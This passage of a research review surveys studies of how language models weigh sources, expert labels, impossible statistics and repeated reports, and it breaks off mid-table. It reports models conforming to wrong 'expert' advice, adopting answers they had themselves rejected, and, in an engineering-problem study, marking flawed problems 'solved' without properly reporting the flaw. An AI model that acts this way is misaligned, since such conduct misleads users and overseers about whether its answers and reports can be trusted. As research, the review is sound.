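A model may side with a real newspaper because the newspaper's claim matches its training data. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, ruled this out by using made-up facts and made-up sources. They took descriptions of 373 fictional people, buildings, organizations and other entities, and changed one detail at a time to an equally plausible value, which produced 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables. In one pair, both tables describe a small business owner named Sarah Kim and differ only in her date of birth. One table might be attributed to the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights and the other to the social media user @GrantedMortal7505. The model has to choose between the two dates.

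For each pair, the researchers measured how much the sources changed the probability of an answer:

source preference = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables without sources)

P(A | …) is the model's token probability for the answer in table A, rescaled so that the probabilities of the two answers add up to 1. A positive result means A's source helped A more than B's source helped B. The subtraction removes any preference the model had for the date itself. Many models also favour a table because of its position in the prompt, so the researchers ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

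All 13 models, which had between 3 and 72 billion parameters, preferred a table with a source to one marked "No source available". Overall, they preferred government sources, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 ranked both government sources and newspapers above individuals and social media users. The overall order stayed the same when the researchers reworded the instructions.

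The order doesn't show how large the preferences are. In Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, a government source had a 29.6-point advantage over a table with no source, but only a 3.4-point advantage over a social media user. For this model, having any source mattered far more than the kind of source. The order is also fragile, since showing the social media table twice reversed it.

All the models also tended to side with the more popular source when the researchers added circulation figures to the newspapers or follower counts to the social media accounts. To check that the models weren't just drawn to large numbers, the researchers presented the same figures as article ID numbers, and the preference disappeared. Personal details had much weaker effects, with most models slightly favouring women, older people and people with academic titles.

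A careful reader might refuse to choose, because two tables about a fictional birthday can't settle the matter. Schuster and colleagues therefore added the option "Can't be answered". Most models gave it little probability, and OLMo-2-32B gave it 0.2% whether or not the sources were named. Naming the sources lowered this probability from 59.4% to 45.8% in Qwen2.5-32B, as expected if the names were informative, but raised it from 46.2% to 55.9% in Qwen2.5-14B. Eleven of the 13 models still ranked the source types in the same order as they had without the added option.

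The researchers also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible, without showing any tables. This gave 195 comparisons of stated and actual preferences (15 pairs of source types for each of 13 models). In 139 of them, the stated preference had the same direction as the actual one but was significantly stronger. In 38, it had the opposite direction. Stated preferences would thus usually exaggerate a source's influence, and would get the direction wrong about one time in five.

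### Named outlets, journals and shops

Testing what models have learned about particular organizations requires real names rather than invented ones. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, tested twelve mostly small models on real news outlets, academic journals and online shops. In a typical trial, the model read two news stories with the same content, each tagged with a different outlet, and picked the one with higher journalistic standards. Any consistent preference must come from the outlet's name. The larger models had strong preferences and largely agreed with one another, while the smallest had weak ones. Here too, some models ranked the outlets quite differently when asked about them directly than their choices between stories implied.

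These preferences depended on the subject. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers on health and medicine, but only 19% of the time for papers on computer vision. They chose Best Buy, an electronics retailer, in 97% of comparisons for electronics and 51% for groceries. The effect was weaker for news outlets, perhaps because most cover many subjects.

A source's reputation can help it only if the model recognizes the source. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when the prompt used that name, but in 53% when it used the organization's X handle, @apfactcheck. Models treated different forms of a name alike mainly when the forms looked similar, so an impostor could benefit from using a name that resembles a trusted source's.

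In further tests, Khan and colleagues replaced the names with credentials. Every model preferred journals with a higher h5-index, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles. Follower counts had mixed effects, and some models preferred the outlet with fewer followers. GPT-4.1-Mini preferred fewer followers when asked directly, but favored outlets with more followers when choosing between stories. Models also responded differently to an outlet's age than to its founding date, although the two contain the same information. Schuster and colleagues, by contrast, found that all models preferred accounts with more followers. One possible reason for the difference is that they compared accounts with fewer than 100 followers to accounts with at least 1,000, whereas established news outlets all have many followers.

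A source's name can also outweigh what an article contains. For each of 3,855 news events, Khan and colleagues asked models to choose one of three articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Most models favoured the left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names without changing the articles, the choices shifted noticeably towards articles that now had the favoured names. Telling the models not to favour any source did little to change this.

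Khan and colleagues could not determine where the preferences come from. They counted how often each outlet appears near the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten collections of training text, but the counts didn't match the rankings. Fox News ranked low despite having higher counts than CNN and the BBC, which ranked high. Training after the base model plays some part, since two models built on the same Llama base had very different preferences.

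All these trials measure which article, paper or shop a model would choose. A model could rank the BBC above a tabloid because of its standards and still repeat a figure from either.

### Three standards for revising an answer

Ashkinaze and colleagues tested whether a source's reputation changes the answer a model gives. In each trial of their benchmark, Learn2Discern, a model revises a numerical answer after reading a news site's figure. They chose 132 real news sites, 22 for each combination of three popularity levels and two reliability levels, to separate the effects of popularity and reliability. The reliability scores combine ratings from several organizations, and the popularity scores come from PageRank, which is based on links between websites.

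The benchmark scores a model against three standards. Two of them depend on how far the model moves and on how much the site's figure would help:

movement = |second answer − first answer|

improvement = |first answer − truth| − |site's figure − truth|

Suppose a model answers that Africa has 50 countries, when it has 54. The model's error is 4. A site that gives 53 has an error of 1, so the improvement is 4 − 1 = 3. A site that gives 40 has an error of 14, so the improvement is 4 − 14 = −10.

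- Source discernment is the rank correlation between movement and the site's reliability.
- Truth discernment is the rank correlation between movement and improvement.
- Correct defence is the share of right answers that the model keeps when a site gives a wrong figure.

A rank correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship. The table gives the results for seven of the thirteen models.

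| Model | Source discernment | Truth discernment | Correct defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.03 | −0.04 | 0.58 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.03 | −0.25 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.92 |

Across all the models, movement correlated very weakly with both reliability (0.03) and popularity (0.07), though the correlation with popularity was about twice as large. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that the models learned to use popularity as a shortcut for trustworthiness.

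Newer models were better than older ones at truth discernment and correct defence, and larger models usually beat smaller ones. Source discernment showed no such trend. GPT-4o scored about twice as high as both the smaller GPT-4o mini and the newer GPT-5. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that a model with better general reasoning can more easily tell whether a claim fits what it knows, but judging a news site takes specific knowledge it may not have learned in training.

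A model that adopts every figure in full will have negative truth discernment if its first answer was roughly right, because it moves furthest for the figures furthest from that answer, which are also the least accurate. This probably explains the low score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which gave up nearly half of its right answers. A truth discernment near zero therefore implies some resistance to bad claims. Even so, when the thirteen models changed a wrong answer, the new answer was further from the truth 51% of the time.

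Source discernment has a different problem, which is that much of the variation in movement comes from the size of the numbers rather than the source. The questions range from general trivia to World Bank statistics. A second measure avoids this by comparing pairs of trials with the same question and the same degree of error. With ties counted as half, the more reliable site moved the answer further in 51% to 52% of pairs, where chance is 50%. Ties pull this score toward 50%, and they must be common, because the models left their answer unchanged in 48% of trials. But even if half of the pairs were ties, a score of 52% would mean that the more reliable site moved the answer further in only 54% of the others.

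The prompt's wording might also have made the models discount every site, since "[Source] said the answer is…" resembles hearsay from the user. In Jhang's experiment, such wording reduced the effect of new information in most models. Ashkinaze and colleagues therefore repeated some trials with GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini, telling the models that they had searched the web and found the claim themselves. Source discernment stayed between 0.00 and 0.04 and did not differ significantly from zero under any wording.

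Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that we should judge a revision by the support available at the time, because credible evidence can point to a wrong answer. That reasoning counts against truth discernment and correct defence as standards, but not against source discernment. A model that drops a right answer after an excellent newspaper contradicts it fails at correct defence, though it may have weighed the evidence well. Source discernment doesn't depend on whether the newspaper was right this time, so it is the fairest of the three standards for judging how a model uses sources.

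### Misjudging a source or ignoring the judgment

A model can fail to favour reliable sites because it doesn't know which ones are reliable, or because it knows and doesn't use that knowledge. To tell these failures apart, Ashkinaze and colleagues added a step to the prompt. The model first rated the site's reliability from 0 to 1, then answered again, with instructions to shift its answer further for a more reliable site.

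The models' ratings of the sites correlated at 0.41 with the official scores, so the ratings were partly accurate but contained many mistakes. Movement correlated at only 0.09 with the official scores, but at 0.46 with the models' own ratings. Because 0.46 is far below 1, Ashkinaze and colleagues conclude that the models substantially fail to apply their own ratings, however accurate those ratings are. Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap in Qwen3.5-27B, which could identify the better track record but hardly used it. Other models that identified it about as well used it much more.

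The correlation of 0.46 may overstate how far the models act on their view of a site. They rated the site after seeing the claim, so an absurd figure in the claim could have lowered both the rating and the movement, whatever the site. The correlation between official reliability and movement suggests this may have happened. It is about half the roughly 0.19 (0.41 × 0.46) one would expect if official reliability affected the answers only through the models' ratings. The difference could arise if a model's rating of the same site varied from one claim to the next. The models also had explicit instructions to use their ratings, which they don't have in ordinary use.

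### Answers labelled as coming from experts

Labels such as "expert" require no knowledge of particular organizations, and they have a much larger effect. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave four models yes-or-no questions and added a sentence such as "I asked 9 domain experts the same question and they all answered NO." Other versions attributed the answer to friends or other language models. The group's answer was correct on a random half of the questions. The table shows how often the models gave the wrong answer when nine advisers had all given it. The second column shows the range across the four models when they had no advice.

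| Task | Wrong with no advice | Wrong after nine language models | Wrong after nine experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 10–12% | 16.0% | 36.5% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 4–11% | 15.5% | 39.0% |
| Moral judgment | 13–38% | 38.7% | 63.9% |

Friends had about the same influence as other language models. In a second experiment, one person and one language model gave opposite answers. The tested models rarely changed their own answer. When they did, they moved towards the person in 81% to 95% of cases, depending on the task, if that person was an expert, but in 28% to 40% of cases if the person was a friend, so the other language model had more influence than a friend.

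Bajaj and Tiganj call the errors after wrong advice "harmful conformity". The expert label carried no information in this experiment, but the models had no way of knowing that. If the nine experts had judged independently and were each right 80% of the time, each would contribute a likelihood ratio of 4, for a combined ratio of 4⁹, or about 260,000. An ideal reader who believed the report would follow them nearly every time. The models often refused to follow the experts, which makes sense only if they doubted the user's report, doubted that the experts were independent, or had very strong evidence of their own, as they might when the prompt includes the passage that answers the question.

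*Who Endorsed It?* (2026) found that the more expert the person endorsing an answer, the more the endorsement affected the accuracy of the models tested. Endorsements of right answers raised accuracy, and endorsements of wrong answers lowered it. Wrong endorsements from highly qualified people also made the models more confident in their errors. Models that reason at length before answering were about as easy to mislead as those that don't.

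### Why the order of sources seems to disappear

The order Schuster and colleagues found conflicts less than it seems to with the near-zero correlations Ashkinaze and colleagues reported. Source discernment was above zero by more than its margin of error in all thirteen models, so the models favoured reliable sites slightly. A study with thousands of trials can detect a small preference, so "significant" in either paper doesn't mean large. But an expert or a textbook plainly has more influence than anything Ashkinaze and colleagues saw, and this difference needs an explanation.

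One possible explanation is that the tasks differ. Schuster and colleagues made models choose between two passages, so a slight preference for one source could decide the answer. In Learn2Discern, the model has already given an answer and can keep it. Experiments by Shapira and colleagues suggest this is not the main reason. They took multiple-choice questions that GPT-5.6 and Claude models had answered correctly, then added a sentence in favour of a plausible wrong option. The models adopted the wrong option far more often when the sentence attributed it to a professor, a textbook or a lookup tool than when it said the user believed it. They adopted it least often when it was attributed to someone the user had asked. Credible sources also had more influence than less credible ones when the model had committed to the right answer earlier in the conversation.

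The size of the effect varied greatly between models. In a further test, half the questions were ones the model had first got wrong, and for these the added sentence gave the right answer. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the suggested answer 78% of the time when it came from the user and 98% when it came from a credible source. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 21% and 27%. These rates depended much more on the model than on whether the suggestion came from the user or a textbook.

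Prior knowledge is another possible explanation. Nobody can know Sarah Kim's real date of birth, and the source should have more influence when a model has no prior view. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the effect of evidence depends on its source, how far the model already supports an answer, and how well the model can solve the problem itself. Prior knowledge probably reduced the influence of sources in Learn2Discern, but it can't explain why so little remained. The models began with a wrong answer in most of those trials, and Shapira and colleagues' models responded strongly to sources even on questions they could answer.

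The best explanation is that some sources differ in type, while others differ only in quality within a type. Any reader can recognize the type of source from words like "registry", "professor" and "textbook". The sources in Learn2Discern are all news sites, which Schuster and colleagues' order would rank equally. To distinguish a careful local news site from a careless one, a model must have learned something about each, and the correlation of 0.41 shows that this knowledge is patchy. Models can also learn that a site is popular more easily than that it is accurate, because popular sites appear more often in training text.

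Khan and colleagues' models did have strong preferences among news outlets, but those outlets included some of the best known in the world, and the prompt asked about journalistic standards, which made reputation central to the question. Ashkinaze and colleagues' basic prompt asked only, "What do you think now?" When they had the models rate each site first, source discernment rose from about 0.03 to 0.09. No experiment here varies both the task and the type of source in the same models, so it is still an inference that these differences explain the apparent conflict.

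These studies also don't show whether the GPT-6 series or its competitors can tell a good news site from a bad one. The Schuster and Khan studies tested models from 2024 and early 2025, many of them small, and the newest model in the Ashkinaze study was GPT-5. The Shapira study used more recent models but compared only broad types of source.

### Is institutional trust the right standard?

So far, a model has counted as doing well if it gave more weight to governments, experts and highly rated outlets. Schuster and colleagues decline to recommend their ranking of sources as a rule. They think trust in institutions is generally good, but say that lobbyists can capture an institution and that people on the margins of society are sometimes more credible than official sources. Khan and colleagues also take no position on whether the preferences they found are desirable.

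Bayes' rule supports this caution, because the likelihood ratio of a report depends on what is being reported as well as who reports it. A civil registry has little reason to misstate a birthday, so its record is strong evidence. If the same government would deny that its police had beaten a prisoner whether or not they had, the likelihood ratio of its denial is close to 1, and a video from an unknown account could be much stronger evidence. A model that always ranks government sources first may therefore be badly wrong about the prisoner.

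Ratings of news outlets have a similar weakness, because they give each site a single score covering all subjects. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), a study of how models weigh scientific and spiritual testimony, treats this as a core limitation of such ratings. The ratings are also disputed. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) compares models' views of news outlets with scores from the rating site Media Bias/Fact Check. It describes the site as contested and centred on the English-speaking world, so it treats agreement with the scores as agreement with one professional standard. Ashkinaze and colleagues reduce the problem by combining several sets of ratings that broadly agree, although raters who agree may still share a bias.

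This matters most for politics. The models Khan and colleagues tested preferred left-leaning and centrist outlets. That preference is partly good judgment if those outlets are more accurate, and political bias if they aren't. The experiment didn't measure accuracy, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

In a survey by Ashkinaze and colleagues, 96% of the 144 American chatbot users who saw the final wording agreed that a chatbot should change its answer more for a more reliable source. A better way to apply this principle would be to score each source by how often its claims on a given subject are correct, but Ashkinaze and colleagues note that no such data exist on a large scale.

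## Do models discount evidence whose flaws they can detect?

A reader who knows nothing about a source can still check its evidence for flaws. A survey may be too small to support its conclusion, or a report may contain figures that can't all be true. Such flaws lower the likelihood ratio, whoever the source is. Language models can find many of these flaws when asked to review a claim, but they often give the same claim nearly full weight when they have to combine it with other claims.

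### Relevance and marks of quality

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, ran an early test of which evidence models follow. They had GPT-4 write contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and used Google to find real web pages on both sides. A model then read one passage for "yes" and one for "no" and had to answer from those passages alone. The researchers scored each passage by its win rate:

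win rate = contests in which the model gives the passage's answer / all the passage's contests

Each passage was paired with at least five opposing passages, and each pair was shown in both orders. A passage paired with six others would have twelve contests, and its win rate would be 0.75 if the model gave that passage's answer in nine of them.

In four of the five models, passages that closely matched the wording and subject of the question won more often. Reading difficulty and range of vocabulary made no difference. When the researchers then added the sentence "The following text is about the question", followed by the question, to the top of a passage, its win rate rose substantially. Adding scientific references or rewriting the passage in a neutral tone had no effect or lowered the win rate.

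These edits changed only the outward signs of quality. A language model wrote the added references, so a model may have been right to ignore them. Being swayed by the opening sentence is harder to justify, because that sentence gives no evidence for either answer. The models were also poor at reporting what swayed them. When Wan and colleagues asked them to rate how convincing each passage was, the ratings had little relation to the passages' win rates.

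### Figures far from what the model expects

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested whether models resist implausible claims. They collected 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, each with a document that contained the answer, and then altered that answer. For most numerical questions, they multiplied the correct answer by factors from 0.1 to 10.

One question asks for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, which the reference document gives as 30 mg. Without a document, GPT-4o answered 20 mg. It changed its answer to 30 mg when given the original document and to 45 mg when the document was altered to give that dose, but it stayed with 20 mg when the altered dose was 3 or 300 mg. Across the questions, models adopted altered answers less often the further those answers were from the truth.

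The models differed in how well they separated correct documents from incorrect ones. When GPT-4o's own answer was right and the document's was wrong, it followed the document 61% of the time, while that year's Claude Opus did so 31% of the time. When the document was right and the model was wrong, both followed the document 90% of the time, so Claude Opus came close to discounting only the incorrect documents.

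A model can resist an implausible figure without checking whether it is possible. One item in the data set gives the men's Olympic speed-skating record for 10,000 metres as about 49 seconds, which would require a speed of over 700 kilometres an hour. GPT-4o gave the same figure when it had no document. It then rejected a document that gave 4.9 seconds but accepted one that gave 19.6 seconds, which would require skating faster than sound. Its answers depended on its prior. A prior doesn't help when a claim is plausible but the evidence offered for it contradicts itself.

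### One analyst against three other sources

In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested six models on this second kind of flaw in over a million trials. In each trial, an AI assistant reads an invented workplace chat in which four sources disagree about a number, then gives an estimate. The chats cover customer retention at a company seeking investment, the return on an advertising campaign, and the prevalence of a disease.

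In the retention chat, the sources are a senior partner, a bank, one of the company's customers and an in-house analyst. When the analyst disagrees with the rest, the other three might put retention at 45%, 48% and 45%, while the analyst puts it at 75%. The researchers varied the presentation of the analyst's message across six levels.

| Presentation | Contents of the analyst's message |
|---|---|
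| Bare claim | 75%, from a "churn model" |
| Sound method only | The same figure, based on 18 months of data on 2,400 accounts |
| Sound method, valid statistics | The same method, with a 95% confidence interval of 72–78% |
| Sound method, impossible statistics | The same method, with an interval of 74.97–75.03% and a tiny p-value |
| Misapplied method only | Technical terms that don't suit the task, such as a "heteroskedasticity adjustment" |
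| Misapplied method, with statistics | The same terms, with a measure of how well the model fits |

The researchers measured the analyst's influence with the Source Preference Index (SPI), an adaptation of the weight of advice that starts from the other sources' average instead of the model's first answer:

SPI = (model's estimate − average of other sources) / (analyst's figure − average of other sources)

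An SPI of 0 means that the model's estimate matches the others' average, and 1 means that it matches the analyst's figure. In the example, the others average 46% and the analyst's figure is 75%, so an estimate of 60.5% gives an SPI of (60.5 − 46)/(75 − 46), or 0.5.

### Why the interval is impossible

A 95% confidence interval shows how much a figure could vary because of chance in who ended up in the sample. For a proportion p measured on n independent customers, it runs approximately from

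p − 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) to p + 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.75 and n = 2,400, the standard error is 0.0088 and the margin of error is 1.7 percentage points. The interval should run from about 73.3% to 76.7%, a width of 3.5 points. The analyst reports a width of 0.06 points, which is nearly sixty times too narrow. An interval that narrow would require a sample of about eight million customers. Among 2,400 customers, 0.06 points is about 1.5 people. If the 2,400 accounts were the company's entire customer base, there would be no sampling error, but then the analyst would have no reason to report an interval.

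The 75% could be right even though the interval is impossible. The analyst may have made a mistake in the last step, and data on 2,400 accounts may still be better than a remark from one customer. But an impossible interval can't add support to the figure, so Pradhan and Goley hold that a rational reader would trust the analyst no more than if the message had contained no statistics. This standard is lenient, since someone who reports an impossible interval may have made other mistakes too.

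The flaws in the other two chats take more knowledge to spot. In the disease chat, the analyst reports a correlation of 0.97 between data sources that are too noisy to correlate above about 0.75. In the advertising chat, the analyst compares fourteen regions. There are 3,432 ways to choose seven of them to receive the advertisements, so a test that compares the result with every possible choice can't produce a p-value below 1/3,432, or 0.00029, but the analyst reports 0.00003. This flaw is less clear-cut than the others, because the analyst never says which test produced the p-value, and other tests don't have this limit.

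### Found alone but credited in the chat

The researchers first gave each model only the analyst's claim and asked it to check for statistical issues. The models criticized every claim, even the valid ones, so the researchers counted only reviews that identified the specific flaw. All six models flagged the narrow interval in at least 95% of reviews, and Claude Opus 4.5 worked out the plausible range of 73.3% to 76.7%. Five of the six flagged the excessive correlation in at least 75% of reviews, but GPT-5.4 did so in only 20%. No model flagged the p-value in the advertising claim in more than 23% of reviews.

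In the chats where the analyst stood alone, impossible statistics added about 74% as much to the analyst's influence as valid statistics did. For example, if the method alone gave an SPI of 0.50 and valid statistics raised it to 0.60, impossible ones would raise it to about 0.57.

The average combines three quite different scenarios. The next table shows the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence, where 25% would be equal weight. This share is a rougher measure than the SPI because it includes chats in which other sources agreed with the analyst.

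| Model | Retention: method only (%) | Retention: valid statistics (%) | Retention: impossible statistics (%) | Disease: method only (%) | Disease: valid statistics (%) | Disease: impossible statistics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35 | 48 | 43 | 51 | 62 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44 | 66 | 44 | 76 | 84 | 88 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60 | 72 | 60 | 74 | 75 | 84 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33 | 44 | 40 | 55 | 63 | 65 |
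| OLMo 3.1 32B | 35 | 65 | 51 | 74 | 90 | 95 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45 | 62 | 46 | 61 | 69 | 76 |

In the retention chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 gave the analyst no extra weight for the impossible interval, and GPT-5.4 gave almost none. These three models came close to meeting the researchers' own standard. The other three gave the impossible interval between half and two-thirds of the extra weight they gave the valid one.

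The disease chat is the stronger evidence of a failure. All six models gave the analyst more influence when the claimed correlation was an impossible 0.97 than when it was a valid 0.71, although five of them had usually recognized 0.97 as too high when they saw the claim alone. A genuine correlation of 0.97 would be better evidence than one of 0.71, and the models treated the 0.97 as genuine.

An oddly precise number might pull a model's estimate towards it even if the model doesn't trust the source. To test this, the researchers also asked which source the model would rely on most, without asking for an estimate. Across the three scenarios, the models chose the analyst 76% to 100% of the time when the analyst gave impossible statistics, compared with 7% to 36% when the analyst made a bare claim. In the retention chat, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the analyst 94% of the time when the analyst's message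 gave only the method, but 52% when it also included the impossible interval. The model clearly distrusted the interval, although it still chose the analyst most often.

The models didn't give this trust to technical language alone. An analyst who misapplied a method influenced their estimates about as little as one who made a bare claim, and each model identified the problem in at least 76% of cases when it reviewed the misapplied methods on their own. The failure is therefore mostly specific to the numbers. However, these messages also left out where the data came from, so the models may have been responding to that missing detail instead of the wrong method. OLMo was an exception when asked to choose a source, and picked the analyst with the misapplied method and its statistics 78% of the time.

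Other credibility cues had little effect. Disclosing sources' conflicts of interest changed the SPI by an average of 0.02, and giving the senior source a more prominent role didn't change it at all. By contrast, replacing a bare claim with a sound method and valid statistics raised the SPI by 0.45 when the analyst stood alone.

### Questioning a figure and still relying on it

The researchers could read the reasoning of five of the six models. In the retention chat with the impossible interval, these models questioned the analyst's statistics in 12% to 29% of their reasoning texts, even though they had nearly always found the flaw when they saw the claim alone. In the other two chats, no model questioned the statistics more than 6.3% of the time.

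When models questioned the interval in the retention chat, they still endorsed the analyst in 48% to 77% of cases, depending on the model. In one trial, the other sources put retention at about 82% and the analyst put it at 49%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the interval "suspicious" but still gave the analyst significant weight and settled on 52% to 55%, an SPI of 0.82 to 0.91. In another trial, OLMo suggested that the analyst might have manipulated the analysis to get a significant result, then adopted the analyst's exact figure.

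Endorsing the analyst can be reasonable, since a model could dismiss the interval as a slip and still prefer the analyst's data. An SPI close to 1 is harder to defend when three other sources disagree. The percentages are approximate because another language model classified the reasoning. When one of the researchers checked 100 texts by hand, the researcher and the model found questioning in similar numbers of texts (one in 24, the other in 21) but agreed on only 13. Telling the models to check the statistics did not make them discount only the bad ones.

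### What linear probes can find inside a model

A model that gives weight to a flawed statistic may not have detected the flaw, or may have detected it without using that information. Pradhan and Goley looked for traces of the flaw in Qwen3-32B and OLMo 3.1, whose internal workings are open to inspection. Both models process text in 64 layers, and at each layer they represent every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation.

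A linear probe tests whether a weighted sum of these numbers can separate two kinds of text. To build one, the researchers averaged the activations for chats with a sound method and for chats with a misapplied one, then took the difference:

direction = average activation (sound method) − average activation (misapplied method)

The probe scores a new chat by how far its activation lies along this direction. The usual measure of success is the AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random chat of the first kind above a random chat of the second. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

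A probe might succeed by picking up particular words, so the researchers built each probe on one scenario and tested it on another. At the eighth layer, the probe for methods averaged an AUC of 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo. In OLMo it still reached 0.79 after the researchers removed the effect of message length. A second probe, for distinguishing valid from impossible statistics, reached only 0.52 in Qwen and 0.56 in OLMo. Both models therefore represent something general about the type of method, but the researchers found no general signal for whether the numbers are possible.

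The researchers also report that a validity signal exists when the models read the claim alone, with average scores of 0.87 and 0.88, and that the chat suppresses it. Those scores overstate the evidence for this, because the scoring counts a consistently wrong probe as a success if reversing its answers would make it right. For example, a probe built on the disease claim got every comparison backwards on the retention claim. Without this allowance, the average for Qwen falls to about 0.40, which is worse than guessing.

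The models thus seem to have separate signals for particular flaws, even when they read a claim alone. At least one of these signals is also present in the chat. In OLMo, a probe built and tested on the retention chat separated valid from impossible intervals almost perfectly (AUC 0.995), though the probe may have detected the extra decimal places rather than the impossibility.

### What causal tracing adds

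A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the researchers used causal tracing to test which activations affect the answer. They first ran a chat normally and recorded the answer. They then added random noise to the tokens of the analyst's message, which changed the answer. They repeated the noisy run but restored the original activations for chosen tokens at a single layer. If the original answer came back, those activations carried information that the model used to produce it.

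recovery = (restored answer − noisy answer) / (normal answer − noisy answer)

The researchers had the model answer without written reasoning and measured its expected first digit. If this value was 7 in the normal run, 5 with noise and 6 after a repair, the recovery was 0.5.

In Qwen's lower layers, repairing the analyst's message restored the answer. From roughly the fiftieth layer on, repairing the position where the model was about to write its answer was more effective. The wording of the message therefore affects the estimate, which the probes alone could not establish. The pattern was almost the same for valid and impossible statistics. When most of the other sources agreed with the analyst, the wording had very little effect.

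Pradhan and Goley then measured how much each component of Qwen pushed the answer towards or away from the analyst. Some components pushed away when the method was misapplied, but the researchers found no such correction for impossible statistics. They suggest that training is the cause, because published statistics are almost always consistent and a model gains little by learning to check them. They did not test this explanation. Their tracing also leaves out written reasoning, so it can't explain why a model calls an interval suspicious and then relies on it.

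### Other tasks and newer models

Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap between recognizing a track record and using it. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* shows that models can also adopt answers they are able to recognize as wrong. Twelve open models judged proposed answers in one set of requests, and in another they solved the same problems after a user or tool had proposed those answers. In logic puzzles, where an answer must satisfy a list of conditions, the models adopted 93% to 100% of the wrong answers they had rejected when judging them.

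The models were more selective in arithmetic. Gemma-4-31B, for example, adopted a proposed wrong answer 65% of the time when it was the mistake the model most often made on its own, but only 6% of the time when it was a comparable wrong answer. The researchers also found an internal direction that encoded the model's judgment of an answer. Pushing the activations along that direction changed a Gemma model's answers but hardly affected a Llama model's, so a model can contain a judgment that has almost no influence on what it does.

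The newest models are better at rejecting impossible information in at least one setting. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave fourteen models thirty mechanics problems without warning them that one value or assumption in each made the situation impossible. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and GPT-5.6-Sol each rejected all thirty, while the older Claude Opus 4.8 rejected seven and Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected two.

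Three other recent models missed 12 of their combined 90 flawed problems. In 11 of these cases, the model pointed out the flaw, solved a corrected version of the problem and still marked the original as "solved". In eight of those 11, it discounted the bad evidence by setting aside a gauge reading that contradicted the rest of the problem, but failed to report the flaw properly. Claude Opus 4.8 more often pointed out the flaw without discounting the evidence. In five of the eight misses where it pointed out the flaw, it gave figures for an impossible situation.

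These results don't establish that the newer models would discount an impossible interval in a workplace chat, because an engineering problem has no rival sources to weigh and its flaw makes the question unanswerable. Pradhan and Goley tested the Claude 4.5 models, GPT-5.4 and two open models with 32 billion parameters, but newer models have since overtaken all of them. They always used four sources in an invented chat, and they measured reliance through a single numerical estimate, apart from the choice of a most or least trusted source. A model writing a full report could use a doubtful figure but warn the reader about it, and the SPI would not reflect that warning.

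## Do models mistake repetition for independent confirmation?

A report with sound methods and consistent figures can still add no new evidence if it repeats what the reader has already seen in another document. News sites reprint agency stories, and several articles may describe one drug trial. A reader who counts each article as independent evidence will become too confident. Many language models make this mistake when weighing two competing answers, although some recent ones avoid it if the prompt explains exactly how the reports are related.

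### Why ten copies are not ten reports

Suppose a claim starts with a 50% chance of being true. One source has looked into it, and this source is right 90% of the time. The reader hears only from people who relay the source's answer, and each of them independently reports the opposite answer 10% of the time.

A relayed report is correct if the source was right and the relay was faithful, or if the source was wrong and the relay flipped its answer:

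r = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

With even prior odds, one report of "yes" therefore raises the probability to 0.82. Its likelihood ratio is 0.82/0.18, or 4.56.

Now a second person relays the same source's answer and also reports "yes". Either the source said yes and both relays were faithful, or it said no and both flipped the answer. The probability of two yeses is

if the claim is true: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.730

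if the claim is false: 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.090

The likelihood ratio is 0.730/0.090 = 8.11, and the probability rises to 8.11/9.11, or 0.89. A reader who wrongly treats the two reports as independent squares 4.56 and gets a ratio of about 20.8 and a probability of 0.95.

The second relay adds some evidence because it makes it less likely that the message was garbled. But it can't correct the source's own mistakes, so no number of relays can push the probability above 0.90.

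| Agreeing reports | Copies of one relay's report | Separate relays of one source | Independent reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.90 | over 0.999999 |

A reader who counts every report in full becomes nearly certain from a single source. Counting each source only once is also a mistake, because it ignores the real gain from 0.82 to 0.89.

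### One table shown twice

Schuster and colleagues tested whether repetition could overturn the models' preference for government sources over social media users. They set one government agency's table of invented facts against a conflicting table from social media, and strengthened the social media side in three ways. The shifts below are averages over 13 open models, compared with the same conflict between one agency and one user.

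| Social media side | Shift (points) | Side the models then preferred |
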